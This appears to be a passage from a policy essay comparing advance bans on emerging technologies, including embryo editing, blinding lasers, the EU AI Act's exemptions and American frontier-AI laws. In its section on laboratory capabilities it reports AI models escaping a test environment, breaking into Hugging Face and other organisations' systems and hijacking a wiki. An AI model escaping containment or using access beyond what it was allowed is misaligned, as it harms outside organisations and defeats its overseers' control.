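One group of patients did lose a treatment option. Some women carry a disease in their mitochondria, the parts of a cell that supply its energy, and can avoid passing it on if doctors combine their DNA with a donor's healthy mitochondria. The American clause blocks this because the change is heritable. British law also forbade it, but in 2008 Parliament gave ministers the power to make an exception, and in 2015 the Commons approved one by 382–128. In 2025, doctors in Newcastle reported the first eight births. Britain relaxed its advance ban in a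 limited and orderly way once there were identifiable families who would benefit.

China had official guidelines against implanting edited embryos, but no specific criminal penalty. In November 2018 the scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to resist HIV, and a third child followed. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison for practising medicine illegally. China then made implanting edited or cloned embryos a specific crime, punishable by up to seven years in prison. This strict rule came after the first use and met little resistance because almost nobody else was offering the procedure.

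That may be changing in the United States. In 2025 the start-up Preventive said it had raised almost $30m for research into heritable editing, and another company, Manhattan Genomics, set out to prevent inherited disease in the same way. Such companies now have investors who would gain if the budget clause disappeared. But in May 2025 the trade group for companies that edit only patients' non-heritable cells joined two scientific societies in calling for a ten-year moratorium on heritable editing. Those companies presumably have little to gain from heritable editing and a lot to lose from a scandal.

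### When an advance ban passes

The bans that passed were narrow, and a narrow ban needs the support of people who want a broader one. Sweden and the ICRC accepted a laser protocol that was weaker than their own proposals. American opponents of embryo research refused a similar compromise on cloning and got no federal ban. Supporters of a broad AI ban could face the same choice if only a ban on a single capability can pass.

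The British cloning law drew a clear line, which made it easy to write and would make it easy to enforce, since a court can establish whether a doctor implanted an embryo. The laser protocol depends on what a weapon's designers intended, which is harder to prove. It still did better than the autonomous weapons talks, where governments never agreed on what they would be banning.

Whether a ban passes depends less on how many people want the technology than on whether any of them can block the ban. Twenty-five countries could not pass a laser ban while the Pentagon objected, and 98 countries could not start negotiations on autonomous weapons. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, cites the laser protocol as a precedent, but the developers of advanced AI want their product far more than the US Army wanted its rifle-mounted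 laser.

These rules passed when an event made them urgent, which is later than the case for early rules suggests. Sweden's proposals on laser weapons failed in 1973 and 1986, when the weapons seemed remote, and succeeded in 1995, when a factory was about to make them. Britain acted when a court ruling left cloning unregulated, and Congress acted months after scientists had edited an embryo. Each opportunity was short, and people who had already done the preparatory work could use it. The ICRC had finished its studies of laser injuries four years before the Vienna conference, which settled the protocol in a few half-day sessions.

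## The EU AI Act: exemptions for systems already on the market

The European Parliament approved the AI Act in March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, and the Act came into force that August. Unlike the laws on blinding lasers and cloning, which banned things that nobody was selling, the AI Act covers a wide range of products, some on sale for years and others not yet invented. Its drafters therefore had to decide how to treat existing products, and they did so differently for each part of the Act.

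Article 5 bans certain practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unfair treatment. Companies may sell "high-risk" systems if the systems meet requirements on matters such as data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. High-risk systems include stand-alone software for sensitive purposes, such as screening job applicants, and parts of products that already need safety checks, such as medical devices and toys. Developers of general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, have separate duties, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce the risks.

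These parts take effect on different dates, and Article 111 covers what is already on the market by then. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the European Union, 2026), an amending regulation, changed the article in July 2026. The amended article works as follows.

| What the Act covers | Treatment of what is already on the market |
|---|---|
| Banned practices | No exemption |
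| Stand-alone high-risk systems marketed before 2 December 2027 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems in products, marketed before 2 August 2028 | Exempt unless the design changes significantly |
| High-risk systems intended for public authorities | Must comply by 2 August 2030 |
| General-purpose models marketed before 2 August 2025 | Must comply by 2 August 2027 |
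| Generators of synthetic text, images, audio or video marketed before 2 August 2026 | Must mark their output as artificial by 2 December 2026 |

The EU was therefore able to regulate existing products. Its bans apply to all systems, including those already on the market, and since 2 December 2026 they have covered "nudifier" systems, which make sexual images of real people without their consent. Makers of existing image and text generators got only four months to start marking their output as AI-generated. Only high-risk systems in private use got an exemption with no end date.

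The Act's most generous exemption is oddly placed, because exemptions do the most harm when the exempt systems stay in use longest. Many of the general-purpose models on sale before August 2025 will probably have few users left by August 2027, but a bank's credit-scoring software or the AI in a hospital scanner could stay in use for a decade or more.

### One early sale can exempt every later copy

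The exemption for high-risk systems resembles the Clean Air Act's exemption for old power plants, but it is broader in one way, because it applies to a design rather than to individual units. An American utility that built a second plant to an old design had to meet the limits for new plants. According to the preamble to the 2026 amendments, a company that lawfully sold one unit in Europe before the cut-off can go on selling the same type and model without extra obligations or certification, as long as the design stays the same. For software, one early customer may be enough to exempt every later copy. The Toxic Substances Control Act similarly let companies go on making an existing chemical in any quantity.

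If a system's design changes significantly after the cut-off, the company must comply with the Act in full. This includes a conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the Act's requirements.

Article 111 does not define "significant change". The Act defines a similar term, "substantial modification", as a change that the provider did not plan for in the system's first conformity assessment and that affects compliance or alters the system's purpose (Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This definition is an imperfect guide because an exempt system may not have had a conformity assessment.

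A company that replaces the language model inside its hiring software with a much more capable one has probably changed the design significantly. It is less clear whether retraining the same model on last year's applications would count. Disputes like the one over routine repairs to power plants seem likely, because software changes far more often than boilers do. The prospect of losing the exemption also gives a company a reason to leave an old system alone even when an update would make it safer, which is the new-source bias seen in power plants.

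### How the delay widened the exemption

The original Act set the exemption's cut-off at 2 August 2026 for all high-risk systems. The requirements were due to start that day for stand-alone systems and a year later for systems in products. The 2026 amendments postponed the requirements to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for systems in products, and moved the cut-off to match. High-risk systems first marketed during the extension, which is 16 months for stand-alone systems and two years for systems in products, would have been covered under the old text but are now exempt.

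Under the original text, a company that started selling a hiring system in March 2027 would have missed the cut-off by seven months. It would have had to check its data for bias, arrange for human oversight and complete a conformity assessment before its first sale. Under the amended text, it would not have to do any of this, and it could still sell the same software to new employers in 2035. It could also redesign the system completely in November 2027, because only changes from 2 December onwards count. If it made a significant change in June 2028, the requirements would apply in full.

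A competitor that launches a similar system in January 2028 will have to comply from the start. The first company therefore has lower costs, like the existing factories in Buchanan and Tullock's example. Its customers still have some protection, because European laws on personal data and discrimination apply to exempt systems too.

If the company had designed the system for public employment offices, it would have to comply by 2 August 2030. Private employers, banks and insurers have no such deadline. The amendments did not change the 2030 date, so the longest possible exemption for public-sector systems fell from four years to 32 months. Revesz and Lienke suggested a fixed end date for old power plants too.

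### The arguments about the delay

Critics attacked the plan while the Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states' governments, were still negotiating. Soares (2026) interviewed several of them for *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight*. Sergey Lagodinsky, a German Green member of the Parliament who had helped negotiate the original Act, called the exemption "a loophole". Laura Caroli, another former negotiator, warned that a hiring system sold before December 2027 might stay outside the Act indefinitely. Bram Vranken of Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against corporate lobbying, expected that a large part of the high-risk systems sold by then would never have to comply.

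They also objected that the new dates reward companies for selling early. Lagodinsky thought the incentive was strongest for the riskiest systems, since companies have the most obligations to avoid there. The Clean Air Act left no time for such a rush because its cut-off was the date on which EPA proposed a limit, whereas the EU announced its cut-off 16 months ahead.

It is hard to predict how many companies will hurry to sell before the cut-off. Selling early saves the most money on a system that is nearly finished and will need few changes, such as a credit-scoring model. It saves little on a chatbot that its maker rebuilds twice a year, because the first significant change after the cut-off ends the exemption. Vranken's prediction is therefore most likely to come true for systems that rarely change.

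Legislators explained the delay in the amendments' preamble. The technical standards on how to comply were late, and member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules and the bodies that would carry out conformity assessments. Legislators concluded that keeping the original date would raise costs by more than they could justify. This is reasonable, since a company cannot easily pass an assessment that nobody is ready to carry out.

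The argument justifies starting the requirements later, but it doesn't show that the exemption had to grow as well. Legislators could have kept the cut-off at 2 August 2026 and required systems sold after that date to comply from December 2027. The original Act treated products roughly this way. As worded, it would have required a high-risk product first sold between August 2026 and August 2027 to comply once the requirements for products began.

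Supporters could reply that a company selling in that gap would have to design its system before the standards existed and perhaps rebuild it afterwards. Owners of old power plants made a similar reliance argument. It is weaker for AI companies, which had known the main requirements since 2024, than for owners of plants built in the 1950s, who could not have anticipated the Clean Air Act.

### Lobbying between adoption and application

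Industry had two years to lobby between the Act's adoption and the date when most of the high-risk requirements were due to apply. Soares reports that two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, calculated that 69% of the European Commission's meetings in 2025 were with business groups and 16% with non-governmental organisations. The Commission proposes EU laws and wrote the first draft of the amendments.

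Vranken described one Commission consultation on AI policy with 11 or 12 participants, all but one of them from industry. According to the two groups, the organisers of another event asked the audience to vote electronically on which provisions were needlessly costly for industry. The preamble to the amendments later cited consultations with stakeholders as evidence that companies needed relief.

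These figures count meetings, which show who had access to officials but not who persuaded them. The two groups also opposed the amendments, and one would expect the businesses bound by a law to ask for the most meetings. Still, the main change would benefit companies, and hardly anyone in the public would notice it. The job applicants a hiring system will reject in 2029 do not yet know who they are, just as future car buyers did not in the 1960s.

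Industry groups also wanted products that already had their own safety laws, such as medical devices, toys and machinery, to be exempt from a second set of rules under the AI Act. Michael McNamara, the Parliament's lead negotiator, accepted that overlapping rules were difficult for companies but warned that the change could end up as deregulation. Caroli said that if a chatbot in a doll told a child to do something harmful, nobody might be accountable until the toy law was updated.

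The industry groups got part of what they wanted. The amendments exempted machinery from the AI Act's direct requirements and required the Commission to add equivalent ones to the machinery law by August 2028. Medical devices and toys remain subject to the direct requirements, but the Commission may now relax those that duplicate requirements in other laws.

The Parliament adopted its position on the new law on 16 June 2026, and the Council agreed on 29 June. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026) records the law's publication on 24 July. It took effect three days later, less than a week before the requirements for stand-alone systems would have started.

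The parts of the Act that already applied fared better under the amendments. The bans remained, and another was added. The amendments did not postpone the duties of general-purpose model developers, which had applied since August 2025. But they did weaken another duty already in force. Companies had been obliged to ensure that staff who worked with AI understood it well enough, and now they only have to take measures to support that understanding.

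Most of the requirements that the amendments loosened had not yet taken effect, as with the second stage of the Clean Water Act and the American mercury limits due in 2027. A distant start date probably made the high-risk requirements easier to pass in 2024. It also meant that in 2026 no company lost an advantage it had gained by complying, and no member of the public lost a protection already in effect.

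### Capabilities that stay inside the laboratory

Under Article 2(8), the Act also does not apply to "any research, testing or development activity" on a system or model before it goes on the market or into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 2(6) separately excludes systems and models developed and used solely for scientific research. According to the original preamble, the Act should respect the freedom of science and not undermine research.

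The Act's rules on future models apply once a company releases a model, or possibly once its staff start using it. The Act largely doesn't cover a capability that a developer has built but is still testing, even though few people would lose anything if it were restricted at that stage.

Developers of the most powerful models must assess and reduce risks throughout a model's life, including during development, and the European Commission says they must evaluate advanced models before placing them on the EU market. But The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out that these duties apply once a model is on the market. A company may therefore have to show that it assessed a model's risks months before release, but may have no such duty if it never releases the model.

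Whether the Act covers a company's internal use of its own AI model is disputed. The Act applies to companies that put an AI system into service, which it defines to include supplying a system "for own use in the Union". In *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, Pistillo (2025), of Apollo Research, which studies the risks of advanced AI, concludes that a system arguably comes under the Act once the company's staff use it in their work, unless the company built and uses it only for scientific research. Testing before that point is arguably not covered. He calls the matter an open question.

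Months can pass between building a model and releasing it. Pistillo notes that OpenAI's staff had GPT-4 for six months before the public did. The research exception could cover much internal use, because one of the most valuable internal uses of an advanced model is research on the next one. And a laboratory whose staff all work in California could argue that its internal use does not take place in the Union.

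These were questions for specialists until July 2026, when OpenAI's models escaped their test environment during an internal cybersecurity test and broke into systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) quotes OpenAI's later finding that an "internal-only research model" had the broadest confirmed role in the incident. Anthropic disclosed that one of its Claude models had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three organisations.

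Lawyers and policy analysts disagreed about whether the Act required the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident to be reported. Küsters, in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident*, thought it probably fell outside the reporting rules because of Article 2(8). Herbosch and Bastians (2026), in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky*, argued that it was reportable but that future incidents might not be. OpenAI informed European regulators about the incident. The company also filed a report after its agents hijacked a German wiki, although it is unclear which obligation this was meant to fulfil.

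The Commission told MLex (2026) that internal use of a model, including testing of this kind, might count as placing it on the market, and that it would judge each incident separately. Lagodinsky replied that this did not give companies legal certainty, and that the Act would need updating if the exclusion covered such cases. He said the risk "materializes with technological availability", not with release. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, said nobody could read the Act as creating a "regulatory black hole" for an experimental agent that escapes.

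The Commission gained the power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. By early September it had sent requests for information to more than 30 AI companies, its first regulatory step under the Act. In October, *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) reported that the Commission was investigating OpenAI and Anthropic. Both companies had already provided documents voluntarily, but *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces these rules, found the documents insufficient and sent formal requests. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, said the Office's requests covered security, outside evaluation of models and monitoring of how people use them.

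Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, cites a Bloomberg report that formal proceedings could open in December 2026 or be delayed until January. The Commission said only that it was assessing the replies from OpenAI and Anthropic. It could fine a company up to 3% of its annual sales. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that, despite the exclusion for research, the incidents might count as a failure to assess risks during internal research.

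If that reading survives a court challenge, the EU will have some control over unreleased models without passing a new law. If it fails, legislators will have to reopen Article 2(8). Developers that now use unreleased models to build the next generation would probably resist harder than they did when the exclusion first passed.

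## American laws on frontier models, and when companies lobbied

The EU's rules for general-purpose models mostly begin at release. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill whose duties began before a developer started training a model. It covered only models larger than any then known, so users would have lost nothing. If rules on future capabilities are easy to pass, SB 1047 should have had little trouble.

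### SB 1047: a rule for models nobody had built

Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote the bill, limited it to models whose training used more than 10^26 operations and cost more than $100m. IRIS Merlin reported him saying that such models, "as far as we know, do not exist today", but soon would. *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis for legislators by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, also described them as "not yet known to exist".

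AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024) reproduces the bill's final text. Before training a model, a developer would have had to protect it against theft, make sure it could promptly shut the model down, and write a safety protocol explaining how it would test for danger. Before releasing the model, or using it in-house for anything except training and evaluation, the developer would have had to assess whether it could cause "critical harm", meaning mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, or comparable harm such as $500m of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure. If an unreasonable risk of such harm remained, the bill would have barred the developer from releasing the model or using it in those ways.

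From 2026 an independent auditor would have checked each developer's compliance every year. If a model caused serious harm or an imminent risk to public safety, the state could have fined its developer up to 10% of the cost of the computing used in training, and up to 30% for a repeat offence. For a model just above the cost threshold, the maximum fines would have been about $10m and $30m.

Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Elon Musk, whose company xAI was building large models, supported it. The California Chamber of Commerce and the trade associations TechNet and Chamber of Progress opposed it. *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill* (Gluck, 2024) reports that many in Silicon Valley, including OpenAI, strongly opposed the bill. Google and Meta objected too. Anthropic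 first asked for changes, then wrote in August that the benefits of the amended bill probably outweighed its costs.

The committee's staff considered the duties modest because developers already claimed to follow similar procedures. But California's Attorney General could have sued to enforce the duties, while companies could drop their voluntary procedures when they became inconvenient. The ban on risky releases might also have let a judge decide whether a company could release a product on which it had spent hundreds of millions of dollars.

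Fortune (2024) reported that August that Wiener had amended the bill in response to the industry's criticism, though he said he had not conceded everything. The June version would have required developers, from 2028, to get a certificate from a state-accredited auditor before releasing a model. The final version would have required a yearly audit instead, and developers would not have had to wait for it before a release. Chemical companies, too, have fought hardest against rules that make them wait for a decision before they can sell.

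The Senate passed the bill 32–1 and the Assembly passed it 49–15, according to JURIST's *California governor vetoes AI regulation bill for over-breadth* (2024). Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco in Congress, had criticised it as a threat to innovation. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024.

In his *SB 1047 Veto Message* (2024), Newsom objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, although smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He called AI a technology "still in its infancy" and wanted rules based on evidence of how its capabilities were developing. He also noted that California had 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. But he agreed with Wiener that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting.

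In the 30 days before he vetoed SB 1047, Newsom signed more than a dozen bills on what he called "specific, known risks" of AI. He accepted many rules on current uses and rejected the one on future models, which is the opposite of what one would expect if future models were easier to regulate. The comparison is imperfect, because the bills he signed were narrow and SB 1047 affected the industry's most valuable future product. The lopsided votes for SB 1047 also suggest that it could have become law under a different governor.

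In *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (2024), policy researcher Leicht gave a more general reason for the difficulty. A rule on future technology causes paperwork and delays immediately, but hardly anyone benefits until later. He thought advocates had also lost credibility by making some risks, such as AI-assisted bioweapons, seem more urgent than the evidence then supported. He would have preferred them to build up government institutes that test models, and wait to push for binding rules until the dangers were more tangible. He conceded that this advice is less persuasive if serious danger might arrive without smaller harms first.

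### California and New York: which duties survived

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of experts, which published its recommendations in June 2025. Wiener used them in a new bill, which Newsom signed exactly a year after the veto. That bill, the California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025), places most of its duties on developers with annual revenue above $500m that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. Each must publish and follow a "frontier AI framework" explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks. It must also publish a report whenever it releases a new frontier model or a substantially modified version of an old one.

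New York's legislature had passed its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, in June 2025. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December on condition that lawmakers amend it, and she signed the amended version in March 2026. The table compares the duties in each text.

| Duty | SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | SB 53, signed in 2025 | RAISE, as first signed | RAISE, as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
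| No release if an unreasonable risk remains | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Ability to shut the model down | Yes | No | No | No |
| Yearly independent audit | From 2026 | No | No | No |
| Safety plan | Must meet a legal standard of care | Developer writes its own and must follow it | Must include appropriate safeguards | Developer writes its own and must follow it |
| Deadline for reporting a serious incident | 72 hours | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
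| Largest fine | 10% of training compute cost, then 30% | $1m | $10m, then $30m | $1m, then $3m |

SB 53 requires little that the leading companies were not already doing. The legislature's findings state that the major developers had voluntarily adopted and published safety frameworks. The law does prevent them from quietly abandoning a framework, because a company must publish and justify any material change within 30 days. It also covers models that a company keeps in-house, which the EU's rules may not. Large developers must send the state summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months.

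The law requires a new report when a model has changed enough, but it lets the developer decide how much change is enough. The developer must describe in its framework how it makes that decision. It could write itself a generous definition, although a competitor or journalist could at least read it. Under the Clean Air Act, by contrast, plant owners and regulators spent decades in court over what counted as a modification.

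Legislators removed several requirements from SB 53 before passing it. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis from July, describes amendments that would have required yearly audits starting in 2030, to allow time for enough auditors to become available. Developers would also have had to disclose whether they could shut a model down, and to publish their assessments of internal use. The enacted law requires neither audits nor disclosure about shutdown, and developers send their assessments of internal use to the state in confidence. Legislators dropped the audits even though they would not have begun for more than four years. The Clean Water Act's more distant deadlines were also the first that industry persuaded a House committee to weaken.

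SB 53 kept SB 1047's 10^26 compute threshold and added a revenue test that leaves out more companies, so Newsom's complaint that SB 1047 regulated only the largest models was probably not his decisive objection. The new bill's duties were much lighter, and between the two bills he had received a report from experts he had chosen. The Senate approved the final version of SB 53 by 29–8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

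SB 1047 and SB 53 differ in timing as well as strictness, because by 2025 companies were selling models above the threshold. Comparing SB 53 with RAISE helps separate the effects of timing and strictness, since New York legislators were considering the same models in the same year. An early version of their bill protected whistleblowers, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York’s Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers* (2025), and the version that California's committee compared with SB 53 also required independent audits. The text that passed, which AGORA's *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025) reproduces, had neither. It still prohibited developers from deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, much as SB 1047 would have.

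That prohibition did not last. Hochul reportedly threatened to veto the bill unless legislators replaced its whole text with California's law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* (2026). In her signing memorandum, quoted in Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she complained that the bill imposed broad obligations "without adequate specificity". *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, by the law firm Wiley, dates the final amendment to 27 March 2026, just over three months after she signed the original. The amended law takes effect in January 2027.

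The New York Legislature's *A. 9449* replaced the original article with a close copy of California's law. It removed the ban on risky releases and cut the maximum fines by 90%. New York kept its 72-hour deadline and added a new office in its Department of Financial Services. Large developers must file a statement with that office naming their main owners, and pay towards its costs. The strict version failed and the light one became law, even though their timing was roughly the same.

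### Illinois adds the audits

*Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) reports that on 6 July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The law also requires them to disclose their safety practices and report major incidents. The bill passed the Illinois House 110–0 and the Senate 52–5, according to MeriTalk SLG. California legislators had dropped the same audit requirement less than a year earlier.

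Legislators cast those votes before OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, so the disclosure of that incident cannot explain them. A more likely reason is that California and New York had already acted. Dougherty (2026) reports that Illinois legislators built on the two earlier laws, and that lawmakers estimated that the three states made up about 40% of the American AI market. California already required developers to write and follow frameworks, so an auditor would have something to check and the extra cost was smaller. The Montreal Protocol also started modestly and became stricter over time.

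This sequence suggests that strict rules can become easier to pass as the technology matures. Audit requirements failed in California in 2024 and 2025 and in New York in 2025, then passed almost unanimously in Illinois once several companies were selling models above the threshold. The evidence is thin because it comes from only three states with different politics. Another possible explanation is that each light law made the next addition look small.

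### When the companies lobbied

Companies lobbied against SB 1047 before they had released any model that it clearly covered. Unlike future car buyers in the 1960s, they knew the rule would bind them. They won changes to the bill in summer 2024 and a veto that autumn.

In 2025, after models above the threshold had gone on sale, the industry was more divided over SB 53. The Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed it, the California Chamber of Commerce and a coalition of technology groups said they would oppose it unless legislators amended it, and Anthropic endorsed it. But the bill was also far weaker than SB 1047, and nobody was proposing to take a released model off the market, so the models' release may not have been what softened the industry's resistance.

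The campaign continued after enactment. OpenAI and Anthropic both expressed support for the law after Hochul had negotiated the changes, according to the encyclopedia article *Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. An Anthropic executive said the two state laws "should inspire Congress to build on them". But at about the same time, Leading the Future, a network of political funds backed by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others, announced plans to campaign against Alex Bores, the assemblyman who sponsored RAISE.

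Leading the Future started in August 2025 with commitments of more than $100m. Meta set up its own funds to influence state elections. In early 2026 Anthropic gave $20m to Public First Action, a group that supports candidates who favour AI safeguards, so frontier developers were funding both sides.

It is hard to judge what this money achieved in the November 2026 midterms, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress. Counting a fund's winning candidates is a poor measure, because funds often back people who would have won anyway. The campaign against Bores may also have had its main effect on other legislators, who could see what might happen to them if they sponsored such a bill.

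The timing of this spending suggests that a rule on future capabilities may not be safe once it has passed. Unlike the owners of old coal plants, the AI companies had no exemption worth defending, and their allies turned to federal preemption, which could remove the state laws altogether.

### Federal preemption

In May 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove that provision. It covered laws on products already in use as well as on frontier models, and many of its opponents cared mainly about existing products. Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee, who led the move to strike it, was worried about protections for children and musicians. The vote is therefore strong evidence of support for state rules on deployed AI, but much weaker evidence of support for rules on future models.

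President Trump tried another route that December, when he ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

The next attempt in Congress was narrower. In June 2026 six members of the House, led by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, published a draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. For three years it would override state laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model, but not laws on how people use or deploy one (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). It would also write existing federal programmes into law (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026).

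The drafters thus left the states free to regulate products in use but proposed to take away their power over the development of new models. The reason may have been constitutional, since a model trained once will serve every state. But leaving products in use to the states also removed the provision most likely to provoke another 99–1 vote, because fewer voters defended state rules on future models than rules on chatbots for children.

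In exchange, the draft would have created federal duties similar to California's for developers with more than $500m in revenue. Trahan's office said the draft would also establish standards for audits and whistleblowers, and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal rules. Fines would have reached $1m a day, compared with a maximum of $1m for a violation of SB 53. The chemical industry had accepted a similar bargain in 2016.

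Safety groups rejected the bargain. Brad Carson, the president of Americans for Responsible Innovation and a former congressman, called federal preemption of state laws a "generational mistake" because it would turn the states' current minimum requirements into a maximum. His group had already paid for advertisements in Massachusetts urging Trahan to oppose it. The Alliance for Secure AI praised the draft's attention to loss of control but thought it offered too little to justify overriding state laws.

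By September, Senate majority leader John Thune, Republican committee chairman Ted Cruz and Democrat Amy Klobuchar were negotiating a much stricter bill, according to a Reuters report summarised in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Their draft would have required developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, and would have let the government block the release of certain models it judged unsafe. Companies could have challenged such decisions in federal court. The draft would also have overridden state AI laws.

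This power resembles the provision that Newsom vetoed and Hochul removed, except that the federal government would make the decision from the start. Senators were seriously negotiating over it within two years of the veto, after a summer in which OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' systems. The senators disagreed about who should run the safety tests, and Gold (2026), in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, reported disputes over how far the legislation should go. By 29 September the talks had stalled, according to Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, and it was unclear whether the senators could introduce a bill before the election.

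Cruz had already cancelled a committee session on the legislation before the August recess, saying he wanted to concentrate on child safety. He put harm from products in use ahead of frontier models, as Newsom had in 2024.

After the midterms, Smith (2026) predicted in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy* that state laws would continue to differ, but that the new Congress might bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. If it does, bargaining over federal preemption will probably resume, because developers still want a single set of rules and Democrats will have more power to demand strict ones in return.

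### Do AI incumbents gain from rules on new models?

Many incumbents could accept the Clean Air Act's rules for new plants because their own old plants were exempt. But a frontier developer has to keep building new models, because its current one loses customers within months if a rival releases something better. An exemption for models already on sale would therefore help it little, and it will be among the first to face any rule on the next generation.

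The companies' conduct over SB 1047 fits this account. OpenAI, Google and Meta could all have afforded the bill's audits and tests more easily than a newcomer. If they had expected those costs to keep competitors away, they would have had a reason to support the bill, or at least to stay quiet, but they opposed it. The funders of Leading the Future also included both Andreessen Horowitz, which invests in start-ups, and Brockman, who runs an incumbent.

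However, a strict rule can hurt an incumbent and still hurt its smaller rivals more, because the cost of an audit or a safety team does not rise in proportion to a company's size. If compliance cost $5m a year, it would add 5% to the cost of a $100m training run but only 0.25% to that of a $2bn one. According to Leicht, when evaluation requirements suited the leading developers, opponents called them regulatory capture, meaning rules that serve the industry they are supposed to control. He also observed that academics who favour open-source AI and companies that were not incumbents largely kept opposing SB 1047 despite substantial concessions.

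Open-source developers had a particular reason to oppose the bill, which required a developer to consider, before training, how others might modify its model in dangerous ways. A company can monitor and block such changes if it sells access to a model on its own servers, but not if it lets anybody download the model. Many smaller companies build on downloaded models. The bill would not have regulated most of them directly, but they feared that it would lead large companies to stop giving models away.

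The laws that passed place more of the burden on incumbents. Under SB 53, a start-up that trains a model using more than 10^26 operations but earns less than $500m a year does not have to write a framework. It only has to publish basic facts about its model, report critical incidents, avoid misleading statements and respect whistleblower protections. In July 2025 the bill's revenue threshold was $100m, a figure Anthropic had used in its own proposal for transparency rules. An incumbent had asked for a rule that would bind itself and spare many newcomers. Anthropic may have wanted this to make the proposal easier to pass, or because it was already doing most of what the rule required, and neither motive depends on keeping competitors out.

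RAISE, as Hochul first signed it, would have treated newcomers more harshly because it covered any company that had trained a frontier model and spent more than $100m on computing for such models, regardless of revenue. A well-funded start-up with no customers would have faced the same ban on risky releases as Google. The amended law adopted California's revenue test, which helped start-ups with large investors, and also lowered the demands on every company.

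In 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate committee that the government should license the most capable models, and a year later his company opposed SB 1047. He may have preferred a federal agency to a state law, as OpenAI said, or he may have found licensing easier to accept when no legislature was close to requiring it. OpenAI later supported RAISE, after the bill's release ban had been removed. In practice, companies have mostly endorsed disclosure rules, which require little extra work because they already publish much of the material.

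A power to block releases would divide the incumbents. If the government held back only the most capable models, as the Senate negotiators proposed, the leading company would have to wait while its rivals caught up. Each rival would benefit until its own next model reached the same level. The leading developer has the most to lose from a strict rule on new models, whereas the owner of the largest fleet of old coal plants often had the most to gain from strict rules on new plants.

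## Proposals to pause AI development or ban superintelligence

The senators who negotiated in September 2026 wanted the government to be able to block individual models at release. Other proposals would stop a whole class of AI before anyone builds it. These are the clearest examples of regulating future capabilities. Since nobody uses superintelligence yet, banning it would not take away any product. The idea has drawn wide support in open letters and polls, but Congress has not passed any version of it.

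### The Statement on Superintelligence

In March 2023 an open letter asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. No major laboratory did. On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the letter, released its Statement on Superintelligence. The statement calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that companies can build it "safely and controllably" and the public strongly supports building it. *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (Hardin, 2026), the institute's announcement, defines superintelligence as AI that can outperform all humans at most cognitive tasks.

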